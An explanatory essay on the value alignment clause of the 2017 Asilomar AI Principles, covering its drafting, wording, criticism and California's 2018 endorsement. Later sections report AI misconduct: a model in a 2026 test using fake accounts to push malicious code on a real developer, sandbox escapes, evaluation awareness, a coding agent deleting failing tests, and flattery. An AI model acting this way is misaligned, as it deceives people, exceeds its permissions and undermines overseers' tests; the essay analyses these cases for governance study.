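# The value alignment clause of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles and its uptake in policy

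## How the Asilomar conference came to adopt a principle on value alignment

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and govern artificial intelligence. AI researchers, company executives, economists, lawyers and philosophers agreed on them in January 2017 at a conference in Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, organised the meeting. Under the tenth principle, the value alignment clause, the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems should match human values, and designers should be able to give assurance that they do.

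That property, goal alignment, is separate from good conduct by a system's users. A bank may misuse a well-designed system, and a conscientious bank may find that its system pursues a goal nobody intended. The clause addresses the second case.

The principles are soft law, meaning published norms that guide conduct but that courts do not enforce. Such norms can still have force. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference, told the technology site Gizmodo that the United States never joined the Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel landmines but, he argued, followed it anyway because breaking so strong a norm would have had serious consequences. Soft law can also move closer to binding law when a legislature endorses it, as California's did with the Asilomar principles in 2018, or when a regulator copies it into a rule.

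In the years after Asilomar, governments and expert bodies wrote their own soft law. Much of it took the form of trustworthy AI lists, which are official or semi-official lists of properties that AI systems should have, such as fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. A large part of the clause's later history concerns whether these lists included goal alignment.

### The problem behind the clause

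At the conference, the phrase "value alignment" was associated with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Russell (2014) had set out the problem in *Of myths and moonshine*, a short comment for the website Edge.org. He was worried about machines' competence, not that they might wake up and turn evil. A capable AI system looks for the action with the highest expected score on a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome and that a human designer presumably has to write. The designer may get it wrong, because human values are hard to specify. A sufficiently capable system will also tend to protect its own existence and gather resources whatever its task, since both help it to finish.

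Russell also put the point mathematically. When a system optimises a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad, as it was for King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

For example, a hypothetical delivery robot has to carry 100 parcels of glassware along a 12-kilometre route. It can drive at 3, 6 or 12 kilometres an hour, with or without $20 worth of padding. The designer scores each option by adding $20 for every hour on the road to the cost of any padding, and the lowest total wins. The score does not include breakage. Without padding, 3 parcels break at 3 kilometres an hour, 12 at 6 and 48 at 12. Padding cuts breakage to a third at every speed.

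| Speed | Padding | Score: time plus padding | Parcels broken | Full cost at $10 per broken parcel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 km/h | none | $80 | 3 | $110 |
| 3 km/h | $20 | $100 | 1 | $110 |
| 6 km/h | none | $40 | 12 | $160 |
| 6 km/h | $20 | $60 | 4 | $100 |
| 12 km/h | none | $20 | 48 | $500 |
| 12 km/h | $20 | $40 | 16 | $200 |

The robot drives at top speed with no padding, because $20 is the lowest score available. It breaks 48 parcels, the most of any setting, and the customers' real bill is five times what it could have been. Nothing in the score rewards breaking glass. But gentle handling costs minutes and dollars, the score counts minutes and dollars, and so the robot trades away all the gentleness it can. (If breakage had no connection with speed or padding, the robot would have no reason to push it in either direction. Russell's "often" covers this: the damage comes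 from things that the score leaves out and that compete with things it includes.)

The obvious fix is to include breakage in the score. If the designer counts each broken parcel at its true price of $10, the robot correctly switches to 6 kilometres an hour with padding. If the designer guesses $1 instead, the robot drives at 6 kilometres an hour without padding and still breaks 12 parcels. Even the correct price for glass does not protect pedestrians on the pavement, because the score omits them too. The designer has to think of everything that matters and weight it properly, which is what Russell meant by values being difficult to pin down.

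Greater ability makes this worse, because a more capable system has more settings to choose from. Russell's sentence is still used to state the difficulty. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, part of the web companion to the 2025 book on AI risk *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes it beside a result from linear programming, the mathematics of optimising a linear score under linear constraints. If such a problem has a best solution, one can normally be found at a corner of the permitted region, which is an extreme.

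Researchers had been trying to improve decisions as measured by whatever utility function someone supplied. Russell wanted them to build intelligence "provably aligned with human values" instead. He thought that even fairly unintelligent systems would need such alignment once they worked among people, and he compared it to containment in nuclear fusion research, which fusion scientists consider essential.

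By January 2017, people were using "value alignment" to mean different things. An attendee who wrote about the meeting on the politics blog Duck of Minerva had asked AI researchers whose values they had in mind. They typically answered "the user's values", whereas Russell had written of the values of the human race. The difference matters even on a small errand, because an assistant sent to the pharmacy could serve its user most efficiently by jumping the queue and stealing the medicine.

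### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, began the epilogue of *Life 3.0* on the flight home from Asilomar and used it to tell the story of FLI (Tegmark, 2017). His New Year's resolution for 2014 was to stop complaining about problems without considering what he could do about them. That year he founded FLI with Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, who offered up to $100,000 a year.

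The Future of Life Institute's first big project was a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The founders wanted AI researchers to stop arguing over how worried to be and agree on work they could start at once. With Russell's help, they drafted a document of research priorities beforehand, which the participants improved at the conference. Almost everyone there signed an open letter arguing that research on making AI robust and beneficial was important and timely. The letter soon had more than 8,000 signatures. Elon Musk gave $10 million for grants. About 300 teams applied, requesting about $100 million in total, and 37 won funding. A separate open letter from the same period addressed autonomous weapons. The institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) presents the two letters as the step before the Asilomar principles.

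The 2015 letter on beneficial AI called for research but did not set rules for how to build AI systems. Tegmark points out that the scariest word in the letter was "pitfalls", and he doubts that the Puerto Rico meeting could have adopted a list that mentions superintelligence and existential risk.

The sequel ran from 3 to 8 January 2017, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre whose staff gave talks there. Grant holders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) presented their work at a two-day workshop, followed by an invitation-only conference of two and a half days. The organisers put participants under a friendly confidentiality agreement, a "FrieNDA", and FLI posted videos and slides only with the speaker's approval. The caption to the group photograph in *Life 3.0* lists just under 150 people, among them Russell, the DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis, the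 AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Musk, and Larry Page of Google.

### How the list took shape

FLI compiled the list from opinions others had already expressed. By the end of 2016, the White House, Stanford University and the engineers' association IEEE had all issued long reports with recommendations, a new industry body called the Partnership on AI had published its tenets, and there were dozens of position papers. Tegmark credits Lucas Perry with reading every document the team had found and extracting the opinions. The team then grouped similar opinions, cut the bureaucratic language and reduced them to a single list of short principles. They also included influential views that people had voiced only in talks. Alignment could have reached the list through either the documents or the talks. Russell's influence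 is the most likely explanation, given his 2014 comment and his part in the 2015 research agenda, but this is an inference from who was involved.

A month before the conference, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent the draft principles to the participants, who suggested changes and additions. The organisers then revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles that interested them most and proposed detailed amendments, some new principles and, as FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) records, "multiple competing versions of a single principle". The organisers then surveyed all attendees on every version of every principle. Some versions won more than 97% support, which was higher than the organisers had expected and allowed them to be strict, including in the final list only principles that at least 90% of attendees agreed with.

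The 90% threshold let a small minority block a principle. If all 147 or so people in the photograph caption had voted, 15 objectors would have been enough. One principle that failed was a favourite of Tegmark's, a warning against strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would have or need consciousness or feelings. The drafters rewrote it many times and replaced "consciousness" with "subjective experience" in the last version, but it got only 88%, which on the same assumption is three or four votes short.

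So at least nine in ten attendees supported the clause, in a form that had survived rival drafts. That is evidence of agreement among the people present, but weaker evidence that they agreed on what the clause demanded, because such a high threshold favours wording that people with different views can all accept. Aguirre told Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret the first principle, on "beneficial intelligence", in many ways. Lin, who called the exercise standard-setting "in a field that has no cohesive identity", recalled much talk at Asilomar of aligning AI with human values but little about which values those were.

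Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted the Asilomar principle against assuming upper limits on future AI, but told the Future of Life Institute that it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was far more worried about job losses.

The final text, on the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) page, has three headings. "Research Issues" contains principles 1 to 5, which cover the goal and funding of research, links between researchers and policy-makers, a cooperative research culture, and avoiding competition that leads teams to cut corners on safety. Principle 2 proposes funding research on questions that include which values AI should be aligned with. "Ethics and Values", the longest part, contains principles 6 to 18, which cover safety, transparency after failures and in court decisions,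 the responsibility of designers, privacy, shared benefits, human control and an arms race in autonomous weapons. "Longer-term Issues" contains principles 19 to 23, which cover catastrophic risk, self-improving systems and superintelligence.

The clause is under "Ethics and Values", between a principle on the responsibility of designers and one on human dignity, rights and freedoms. A reader could therefore set aside the last five principles as speculative and still keep it. Its position also made it easy to confuse with the principle on dignity. Within weeks, Gizmodo quoted the text of that principle, number 11, and told its readers that the concept was "known as 'value alignment'".

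FLI then put the list online for anyone to sign. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 5,720 signatures.

### Early criticism

On 1 February 2017 *The Guardian* published *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, by two scholars of technology and society. Stilgoe and Maynard (2017) approved of the sentiments in the principles but described them as "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie". The Asilomar meeting was invitation-only and had a confidentiality agreement, unlike the democratic discussions their headline called for. Andrew Maynard had attended the meeting, since he is in the group photograph.

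Tegmark anticipated this objection. He admits that some of the principles sound about as controversial as favouring peace, love and motherhood, and he proposes testing a principle by negating it and seeing whether anyone believes the result. Someone who holds that superintelligence is impossible violates principle 19, and someone who thinks research on existential risk from AI is a total waste violates principle 21. The test is fair and those two principles pass it, but both come from the longer-term heading, where the controversial material is. Few people would defend the negation of the value alignment clause, that designers may leave highly autonomous systems with goals at odds with human values. People do disagree about how much assurance to demand and whose values count, but negating the clause does not bring out those disagreements.

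Bill Hibbard, who has written several works on AI ethics, criticized the list in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017) because its two transparency principles cover only the causes of harm and the explanation of judicial decisions. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and means of every advanced AI system. He argued that without this disclosure, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and resolve their ambiguities reasonably, and that such trust has been a mistake many times in history.

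Hibbard considered two objections to openness. The first was that it would teach criminals to build dangerous AI. He answered that data matter more than algorithms, and that governments could detect a secret project by its heavy use of computing power and its need to interact with the world. The second was that companies and states would lose a competitive advantage, which he considered a small loss given the stakes. Hibbard had been at Puerto Rico but was not invited to Asilomar, and he refused to sign. His complaint about the process has some merit, because the breakout groups could add new principles and nobody who shared his position was there to propose one. But with so many attendees from competing companies, a principle requiring firms to disclose how their systems work might well have failed to reach 90% support even if someone had proposed it.

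The conference was modelled on a 1975 meeting at the same site, where about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. In a later and broader criticism, *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that FLI copied the worst features of that meeting: invited experts set the agenda, the public received the conclusions, and voluntary principles helped keep regulation in the hands of the industry. They cite Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 conference and warned in 2008 that scientific self-governance would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. In 2017 much of the leading AI research was already going on inside companies, several of which had people at the conference.

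Some of their details are wrong. They put attendance at over 1,000, about seven times the number in the photograph caption. They also list the AI critic Meredith Whittaker among the notable absentees, but the caption places her in the front row. The caption does not name the others they list, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble. The criticism therefore holds only in a narrower form, since the organisers invited some people who studied the present harms of AI, but many of the best-known were missing.

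The Future of Life Institute told critics that the list opened a discussion. It set up a web forum, *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, where it told visitors they were free to disagree if they did so politely. In November 2017 it hosted Maynard and Stilgoe on its podcast, in the episode *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe*. These invitations were generous, but they came after the text was final, when comments could no longer change a principle.

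Tegmark, too, called the principles "a starting point for more detailed discussions", and he hoped that these would lead to sensible policies. The biologists' 1975 recommendations had stronger institutional backing. As Blue and Hogan recount, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, turned them into guidelines for its grants in 1976, so researchers who wanted the money had a reason to comply. The Asilomar AI principles had no such funder behind them and, as Gizmodo noted at the time, no provision for enforcing or updating them.

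## What the value alignment clause requires, word by word

The value alignment clause is a single sentence of 24 words. The first half gives its scope: "Highly autonomous AI systems should be designed so that their goals and behaviors". The second half gives the standard: "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". The clause does not name who must design the systems or give the assurance. Under Principle 9, designers and builders have a responsibility to shape the moral implications of advanced systems, so the duty presumably falls on them. The list does not specify whom they have to convince.

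In February 2017, FLI began a series on individual principles, starting with value alignment. For *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?*, Conn (2017) asked researchers who had signed the list what they thought of this principle. Most agreed with the underlying idea, but several would have changed the wording.

### "Highly autonomous"

The words "highly autonomous" limit the clause to systems that act largely without a person approving each step. Autonomy is different from ability. A thermostat can run the heating unattended for years but do nothing else, and a very able system that only answers questions leaves every action to the person who asked. The restriction looks deliberate, because principle 9 covers "advanced" systems and principles 6 and 11 cover AI systems of every kind. However, the list doesn't define autonomy or set a threshold for "highly".

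There is a decent reason to limit the clause to "highly autonomous" systems. When a person checks each output, they can reject a bad suggestion that results from a mistaken goal, but when nobody checks, the system may act on that goal. This reasoning holds only if the person really does check.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Conn that he would "wordsmith away" the qualifier, since even a lowly autonomous system should be aligned with human values. He wanted people to enforce the principle on the systems of 2017, partly because he expected the practice to help with harder cases later. Francesca Rossi, then at IBM, called the clause "the one closest to my heart" and wanted to extend it to systems that work closely with a person who makes the final decision.

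Rossi's extension seems more valuable than Walsh's. "Human values" is a grand standard for a robot vacuum cleaner, and ordinary product safety already covers hazards such as stairs and pets. A system that advises a judge or a doctor, however, can do serious harm through someone who trusts it. But in a longer version of the answer, which the Future of Life Institute had published in January, Rossi wanted the human to be sure that the system worked with "values aligned to that person". This changes the standard as well as the scope, because the values are now those of one user. A loan officer who dislikes lending to immigrants would get a system biased against them. Rossi also spoke of "values that we all agree on", so she probably did not intend this, but a clause with her wording would need some limit on which of the user's values count.

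### "Goals and behaviors"

The clause covers both a system's behaviour, which people can watch, and its goals. A goal is what the system is working towards, and people usually have to infer it. The clause needs to cover both because a system's behaviour can look fine while its goals are wrong, or the reverse.

If the company fits the delivery robot with a limiter that holds it to 3 kilometres an hour, the robot still scores its routes by time and padding and ignores broken glass. Its best available score is $80, without padding, and it breaks 3 parcels instead of 48. Its behaviour is now tolerable, but its goal has not changed. If a technician removes the limiter, the robot goes back to 12 kilometres an hour and 48 broken parcels. The slow robot would comply with a rule about behaviour alone. A robot that counts breakage at its true price but has a faulty camera would comply with a rule about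 goals alone, yet it would still drive into potholes.

Goals were easier to discuss when a designer wrote the utility function, as in Russell's 2014 statement of the problem. Developers of a trained system choose rewards or examples, and training shapes the system's behaviour from them, so the goal may not be written anywhere in the code. One agent, trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, circled, collecting points, and never finished the race. This behaviour was so strange that the mismatch with the intended goal was obvious. If the highest-scoring route had also been the fastest way round the course, the agent would have appeared to be racing as intended until somebody changed the track.

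None of the signatories Conn quotes objected to the word "goals". But Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described research that fits awkwardly with it. Dragan's group thinks agents should be uncertain about their objectives and treat what people tell them as evidence of what those people really want.

Suppose the delivery robot knows that broken parcels matter but considers it equally likely that each one costs $1 or $10. It uses the average, $5.50, and its cheapest option is to travel at 6 kilometres an hour with padding, at an expected total cost of $82. If it could ask a person first, it would leave out the padding when the answer was $1 (total cost $52) and use it when the answer was $10 (total cost $100), for an average of $76. Asking is therefore worth up to $6 to this robot. Asking is worth nothing to a robot already certain of its objective, even if the objective is wrong.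 An uncertain system has no finished goal to compare with human values, so an assessor would have to examine how it learns.

A reader who commented on the Duck of Minerva post about the conference suggested dropping utility maximisation. The system would instead match each new action to the closest case in a large stock of past actions that people found acceptable or unacceptable. This would probably handle context better than a formula. It would do less well in situations unlike any in the stock, which is where a highly autonomous system is most likely to surprise people.

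### "Can be assured"

"Can be assured" is the most demanding part of the clause. Principle 6 says that AI systems should be safe and secure, "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". The value alignment clause has no such exemption. Read literally, it rules out any highly autonomous design whose alignment can't be assured, however useful the system would be.

Yoshua Bengio agreed totally with the clause, except that he thought "assured" might be too strong and preferred something like "we'll do our best". He told Conn that many of the things people care about are innate, and that perfect alignment may be impossible because machine learning may not pick these things up and philosophy or introspection may not bring them out.

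Bengio's reasons concern how closely a system can match human values, whereas "assured" is about how confident people can be in the match. An engineer can be very sure that a bridge will hold 40 tonnes without believing that it will hold every load, and the clause does not contain the word "perfectly". Bengio's replacement would also weaken the clause considerably, because a company that did its best, failed and released the system anyway would still comply. A smaller change would have kept the assurance and relaxed the match, for example by requiring confidence that a system will not depart seriously from human values.

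The word "assured" also leaves open what would justify confidence. Russell had written of intelligence "provably aligned" with human values, which suggests a mathematical proof. Extensive test results could also support an assurance, and in everyday English, a company's promise could too.

### "Human values"

Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought the real challenge was defining these values, because people from different cultures, regions and economic backgrounds will have very different opinions about them. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville complained that values are hard to write in a programming language, that humanity does not agree on a common set, and that even the agreed parts change with time. Conn reports Russell's contrasting observation that any human understands the emotional and sentimental values they grew up with. The difficulty is guaranteeing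 that a robot will understand them too. Rossi was hopeful that research could find ways to build the shared values into systems.

Heather Roff, who wrote the Duck of Minerva post, thought the confusion began with the word "values". She argued that "the user's values", the answer AI researchers had typically given her, were what an economist calls preferences, things valuable from one person's point of view. Preferences can be mistaken or vicious, so a system that maximises them may harm its user or other people unless it refuses when it should. To do that, it must take some account of rights, obligations and permissions, which do not depend on what the user wants. Roff concluded that the problem has to include what is good for people in general, as well as getting AI to do what the user wants.

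Her example was an imaginary "BFF app", an assistant designed to be its user's best friend. It infers that the user is stressed and clears all the day's meetings, including the ones the user has to attend. When the user asks for directions to a lunch with someone new, it decides that the user has enough friends and leads them to a remote spot instead. These mistakes are irritating, but it would be far worse if the user were a misanthrope and the app learned to maximise the user's misanthropy.

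The same reader's comment partly answers Roff. Real people's preferences include the well-being of others, except in cases of extreme narcissism, so a system with a full model of its user would not steal the medicine or jump the queue, because the user would be appalled. This is convincing for most users and most errands. But it does not help with the misanthrope, Roff's hard case, and it makes the safety of everyone else in the pharmacy depend on the user's decency.

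In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel separated two questions that people tend to mix up in these arguments. The technical question is how to put values into a system so that it reliably acts on them. The normative question is which values to put in, and who chooses them. Ermon's doubt is normative. Yampolskiy's point about programming languages is technical, but the rest of his complaint is normative. Rossi is hopeful about the technical question and assumes that people have already settled much of the normative one.

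Gabriel doubted that engineers could solve the technical part first and load the values later, because the method may limit which values a system can hold. Many systems learn by maximising a reward, which suits a morality of producing the most good overall but makes rights harder to fit in. Suppose a hospital scheduling system earns one point for each patient treated and loses 100 for each breach of confidentiality. A breach that lets the hospital treat 101 more patients would then raise the system's score. Raising the penalty to 1,000 only increases the number of patients needed to justify a breach, and a right is not supposed to give way whenever the benefit is large enough. An infinite penalty would stop the system from opening any file, since there is always some chance of a leak.

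Gabriel also replied to people who despair of finding shared values. He argued that people need a fair way to choose principles for AI, which they could then accept for different religious or philosophical reasons. This is easier than finding the true morality and persuading the whole world of it, but someone still has to set up such a process and get developers to respect the result.

The lawyer Richard Stevens gave a more hostile reading in *Asilomar AI Principles: Ethics to Guide a Top-Down Control Regime* (2021), an article for the website Mind Matters. He asked which human values the clause meant, who would select them and how, and whether any of them were objective. He thought the drafters had assumed that AI designers, "the anointed class", would have the answers. Principle 2 counts against him here, because it includes the choice of values among the "thorny questions" that need research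 funding. But Stevens is right about the meantime, because a designer who has to ship a product before anyone has settled which values to use will make that choice alone.

### "Throughout their operation"

Under this wording, certifying a system on the day of release is not enough. Developers update systems, customers connect them to new tools, and people use them for jobs nobody planned. Human values can also change, as Yampolskiy said, so a system could drift out of alignment even if it stays the same.

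None of the signatories Conn quotes disputed this phrase. Dragan came closest to discussing it when she called for people and AI to keep refining the goals together. Her view is in tension with the word "designed", because designers do their work at the start and alignment has to last for years. Designers can fix the values in advance, though these will become outdated, or they can build a system that keeps learning from people, some of whom will teach it badly. Microsoft took the second approach with its chatbot Tay in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post abuse.

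The word "operation" is also slightly narrow. It plainly covers ordinary use, but it less clearly covers training and testing, when a system may already be able to affect people outside the laboratory.

### The clause and its neighbours on the list

Four other principles overlap with the clause. Principle 6, on safety, is about harm and security. A system with good goals can still violate it by malfunctioning or being hacked. The principle also allows bad goals in a system too weak to hurt anyone.

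Under Principle 11, on human values, AI systems should be designed and operated to be compatible with "ideals of human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity". It covers every AI system, and the word "operated" extends it to users as well as designers. It also names some values, which the value alignment clause does not. But compatibility is weaker than alignment. A chess program is compatible with human dignity because it does nothing against it, even though it does not pursue dignity as a goal.

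Under Principle 16, on human control, people should choose how and whether to hand decisions to AI systems "to accomplish human-chosen objectives". Stevens calls this redundant, like saying that people will drive cars to destinations that people have chosen. But a car could choose a destination itself. If a passenger asks for the railway station and the car notices signs of a heart attack and drives to a hospital, its goals may match human values very well, but it has taken a decision that nobody gave it. People can also exercise control over a misaligned system, as when a general deploys a weapon system knowing that it pursues the wrong targets.

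Principle 2's question about values is almost exactly Gabriel's normative question, but the principle only calls for research funding. It therefore applies to funders rather than to AI systems.

### Three systems and five principles

Faults in three kinds of system make the differences easier to see. The first is a bail risk score, which estimates the chance that police will rearrest a defendant and which a judge reads before deciding on detention. The second is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, with wide permissions on a company's computers. It might delete the tests that its program fails, or go beyond its task and affect outsiders. The third is a chatbot that flatters its user because users gave flattering answers higher ratings during training.

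| Does the principle cover the fault? | Bail score that learned from rearrests | Agent that deletes failing tests | Agent that affects outsiders | Chatbot that flatters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, value alignment, as adopted | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10, with Rossi's extension | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the meaning of "values" |
| 6, safety | Doubtful | Only if harm follows | Yes | Only if harm follows |
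| 11, human values | Yes | No | Probably | Doubtful |
| 16, human control | No | No | Yes | No |
| 2, research funding | No | No | No | No |

Suppose that 20 out of every 100 defendants in each of two districts commit another offence, but police patrol the first district more heavily and catch 10 of them there, against 5 in the second. A risk score trained on these records will put the risk at 10% in the first district and 5% in the second. It predicts rearrest accurately but not crime, so defendants from the first district look twice as dangerous as those from the second when their actual risk is the same. Principle 11 covers the result, because people lose their liberty unequally. (Roff had used bias in criminal sentencing to point out that somebody decides whose preferences count.) The value alignment clause as adopted does not apply, because a judge makes the decision, even though the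 cause is a standard example of a misaligned goal, in which the developers wanted to predict crime but trained the system to predict arrests. With Rossi's extension, the clause would cover this cause as well. Principle 16 does not help, because the judge freely chose to consult the score.

The clause best fits the case of a coding agent that is asked to make a program pass its tests and deletes the tests that fail. The agent has permission to edit those files, there is no security breach, and a human chose the objective. The agent pursues a clean test report when the user wants working software, and only the value alignment clause directly covers that failure.

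More of the list applies when an agent goes beyond its task, as happened in a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. This was unsafe, nobody had delegated it, and it conflicted with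 what almost anyone would call human values. Deceiving the developer arguably violates dignity as well. But because this happened during a test, an AI developer who read "throughout their operation" narrowly could claim that the clause did not yet apply.

The flattering chatbot violates almost none of the principles. Suppose a user describes a plan to put their savings into a restaurant, and the chatbot calls it brilliant. The chatbot answers one message at a time and leaves every action to the user, so it is not "highly autonomous" and the value alignment clause does not cover it. The user chose to ask and will choose what to do, which satisfies Principle 16. Principle 6 applies only if someone is harmed, and it is hard to argue that a compliment violates human dignity.

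Even with Rossi's extension, whether the chatbot is aligned depends on what "values" means. If it means the preferences users reveal through their ratings, the chatbot is aligned, because users like being told they are right. If it means what users would want if they were well informed, or what is good for them, the chatbot is misaligned, and the restaurant may cost them their savings. Gabriel distinguished these meanings for much the same reason. Principle 2 leaves the choice among them to researchers, and that choice determines whether an ordinary consumer product is faulty.

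### What "assured" can mean in 2026

Most of the assurance that developers can offer comes from testing. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 independent test tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p) to the power of 1,000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the agent fails on fewer than 3 tasks in 1,000, but it could still fail almost 300 times in 100,000 customer tasks. To be equally confident of no more than one failure per 100,000 tasks, the developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real work.

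Recent evidence makes that assumption hard to accept. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. A model could achieve this big improvement by having better goals or by getting better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum reported in October that Anthropic and AISI already disagreed about which of these explained the better behaviour of models newer than Mythos 5. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one of the institute's own tests, in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might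 be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's audits linked such awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company offered little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. UK AISI concludes that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. Developers can give an estimate that they revise when something goes wrong, which is much closer to Bengio's "we'll do our best" than to Russell's proof. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, raised the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

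## How California endorsed the principles and what it has done with them since

In August 2018 California's Legislature endorsed the value alignment clause along with the other 22 Asilomar principles. It used a concurrent resolution, which both houses adopt to express a position and which creates no enforceable duty. The Legislature also used one that year to recognise Global Accessibility Awareness Day. Under the state constitution, the Legislature can make law only by passing a bill, which the governor may veto. A concurrent resolution does not go to the governor.

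A developer who ignores the clause therefore breaks no law. But California committee staff have described a later bill as consistent with the resolution's endorsement of the Asilomar principles, and a state body has treated that endorsement as policy. Neither singled out the value alignment clause.

### ACR 215 in the Legislature

Kevin Kiley, a Republican and the vice chair of the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215) in April 2018. He told Techwire, a news site about government technology, that the Legislature had considered AI only "in a fairly limited and narrow way" and that he expected coming advances to fundamentally disrupt almost every policy area. He also pointed out that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles and that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had endorsed them. These reasons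 would have applied to almost any list of AI principles with the same supporters.

The Future of Life Institute seems to have valued the resolution as another signature on the principles. Its *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the list the most widely adopted effort of its kind, named famous signatories and announced that the Legislature had joined them.

Nobody opposed the resolution in any of its three recorded votes. The privacy committee passed it 10–0 in June, with seven Democrats and three Republicans in favour, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it 5–0 in August and the full Senate passed it 39–0, according to LegiScan's *CA ACR215*. The Secretary of State filed it on 7 September. It had 73 sponsors in a Legislature of 120 seats. Members had little reason to vote against it, however, because it cost nothing and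 bound nobody.

The California Legislature's resolution *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) consists mostly of the principles themselves. It reproduces all 23 with their headings, including the full clause under "Value Alignment". The Legislature then "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values for AI development and "related public policy". The only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to the resolution's author.

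One of the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give reasons, goes a little further. It makes AI's benefits to individuals and society conditional on developing AI in a way that "ensures security, reliability, and consonance with human values". The last phrase sounds like the value alignment clause, though it does not come from the principles, and "ensures" is about as demanding as the clause's "assured". But the recital applies to all AI and does not mention a system's goals, so it is closer to Principle 11, on compatibility with human dignity and rights, than to the clause.

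By adopting the whole list, members also took positions on superintelligence, self-improving AI and autonomous weapons. They spent little floor time on these subjects. CalMatters' *ACR 215* lists four sessions at which the resolution came up, with 62 minutes of recordings, of which the two floor sessions make up 11 minutes, an average of less than half a minute per principle.

The privacy committee had set out its own concerns about AI a few months earlier, in a background paper for a March 2018 joint hearing with the Assembly's select committee on emerging technologies. *Identifying the Promises and Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2018) listed the risks as bias, loss of privacy and unemployment. Its main example of a harmful algorithm was the kind that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It mentioned the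 "robot apocalypse" only as something from films. The committee did ask members to consider "unintended consequences", which could include a system pursuing the wrong goal, but then asked which jobs, races, genders and classes would feel them most.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doesn't appear to have considered ACR 215 a major achievement. The list of measures at the front of its *2017-2018 Legislative Summary* (2019) includes Global Accessibility Awareness Day but not the Asilomar resolution, even though the committee's vice chair had written the resolution. The omission may have been a clerical slip.

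### Using the resolution as policy

Within three months, the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state agency that reviews how California's government works, was treating the resolution as more than an expression of support. Its November 2018 report, *Artificial Intelligence: A Roadmap for California*, called for the state to plan apprenticeships and retraining for workers whose jobs AI would change. The commission argued that sharing the benefits broadly, "as embodied in the Asilomar AI Principles", was "already state policy", so the state should start with its own workforce.

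The commission's reading was generous, since the document only expresses support, but it shows how soft law can gain influence when someone finds it useful. The commission relied on the principles about shared benefit and prosperity. By the same reasoning, the alignment of highly autonomous systems had also become state policy.

Kiley followed ACR 215 with AB 459 in 2019. Assembly member Ed Chau had introduced AB 976 to create an advisory commission on AI in state services, and AB 459 would have required that commission to recommend minimum standards for state agencies that use AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *AB 459 (Kiley)* (2019), quotes Kiley saying that ACR 215 "was only the first step" and that the new bill built on it.

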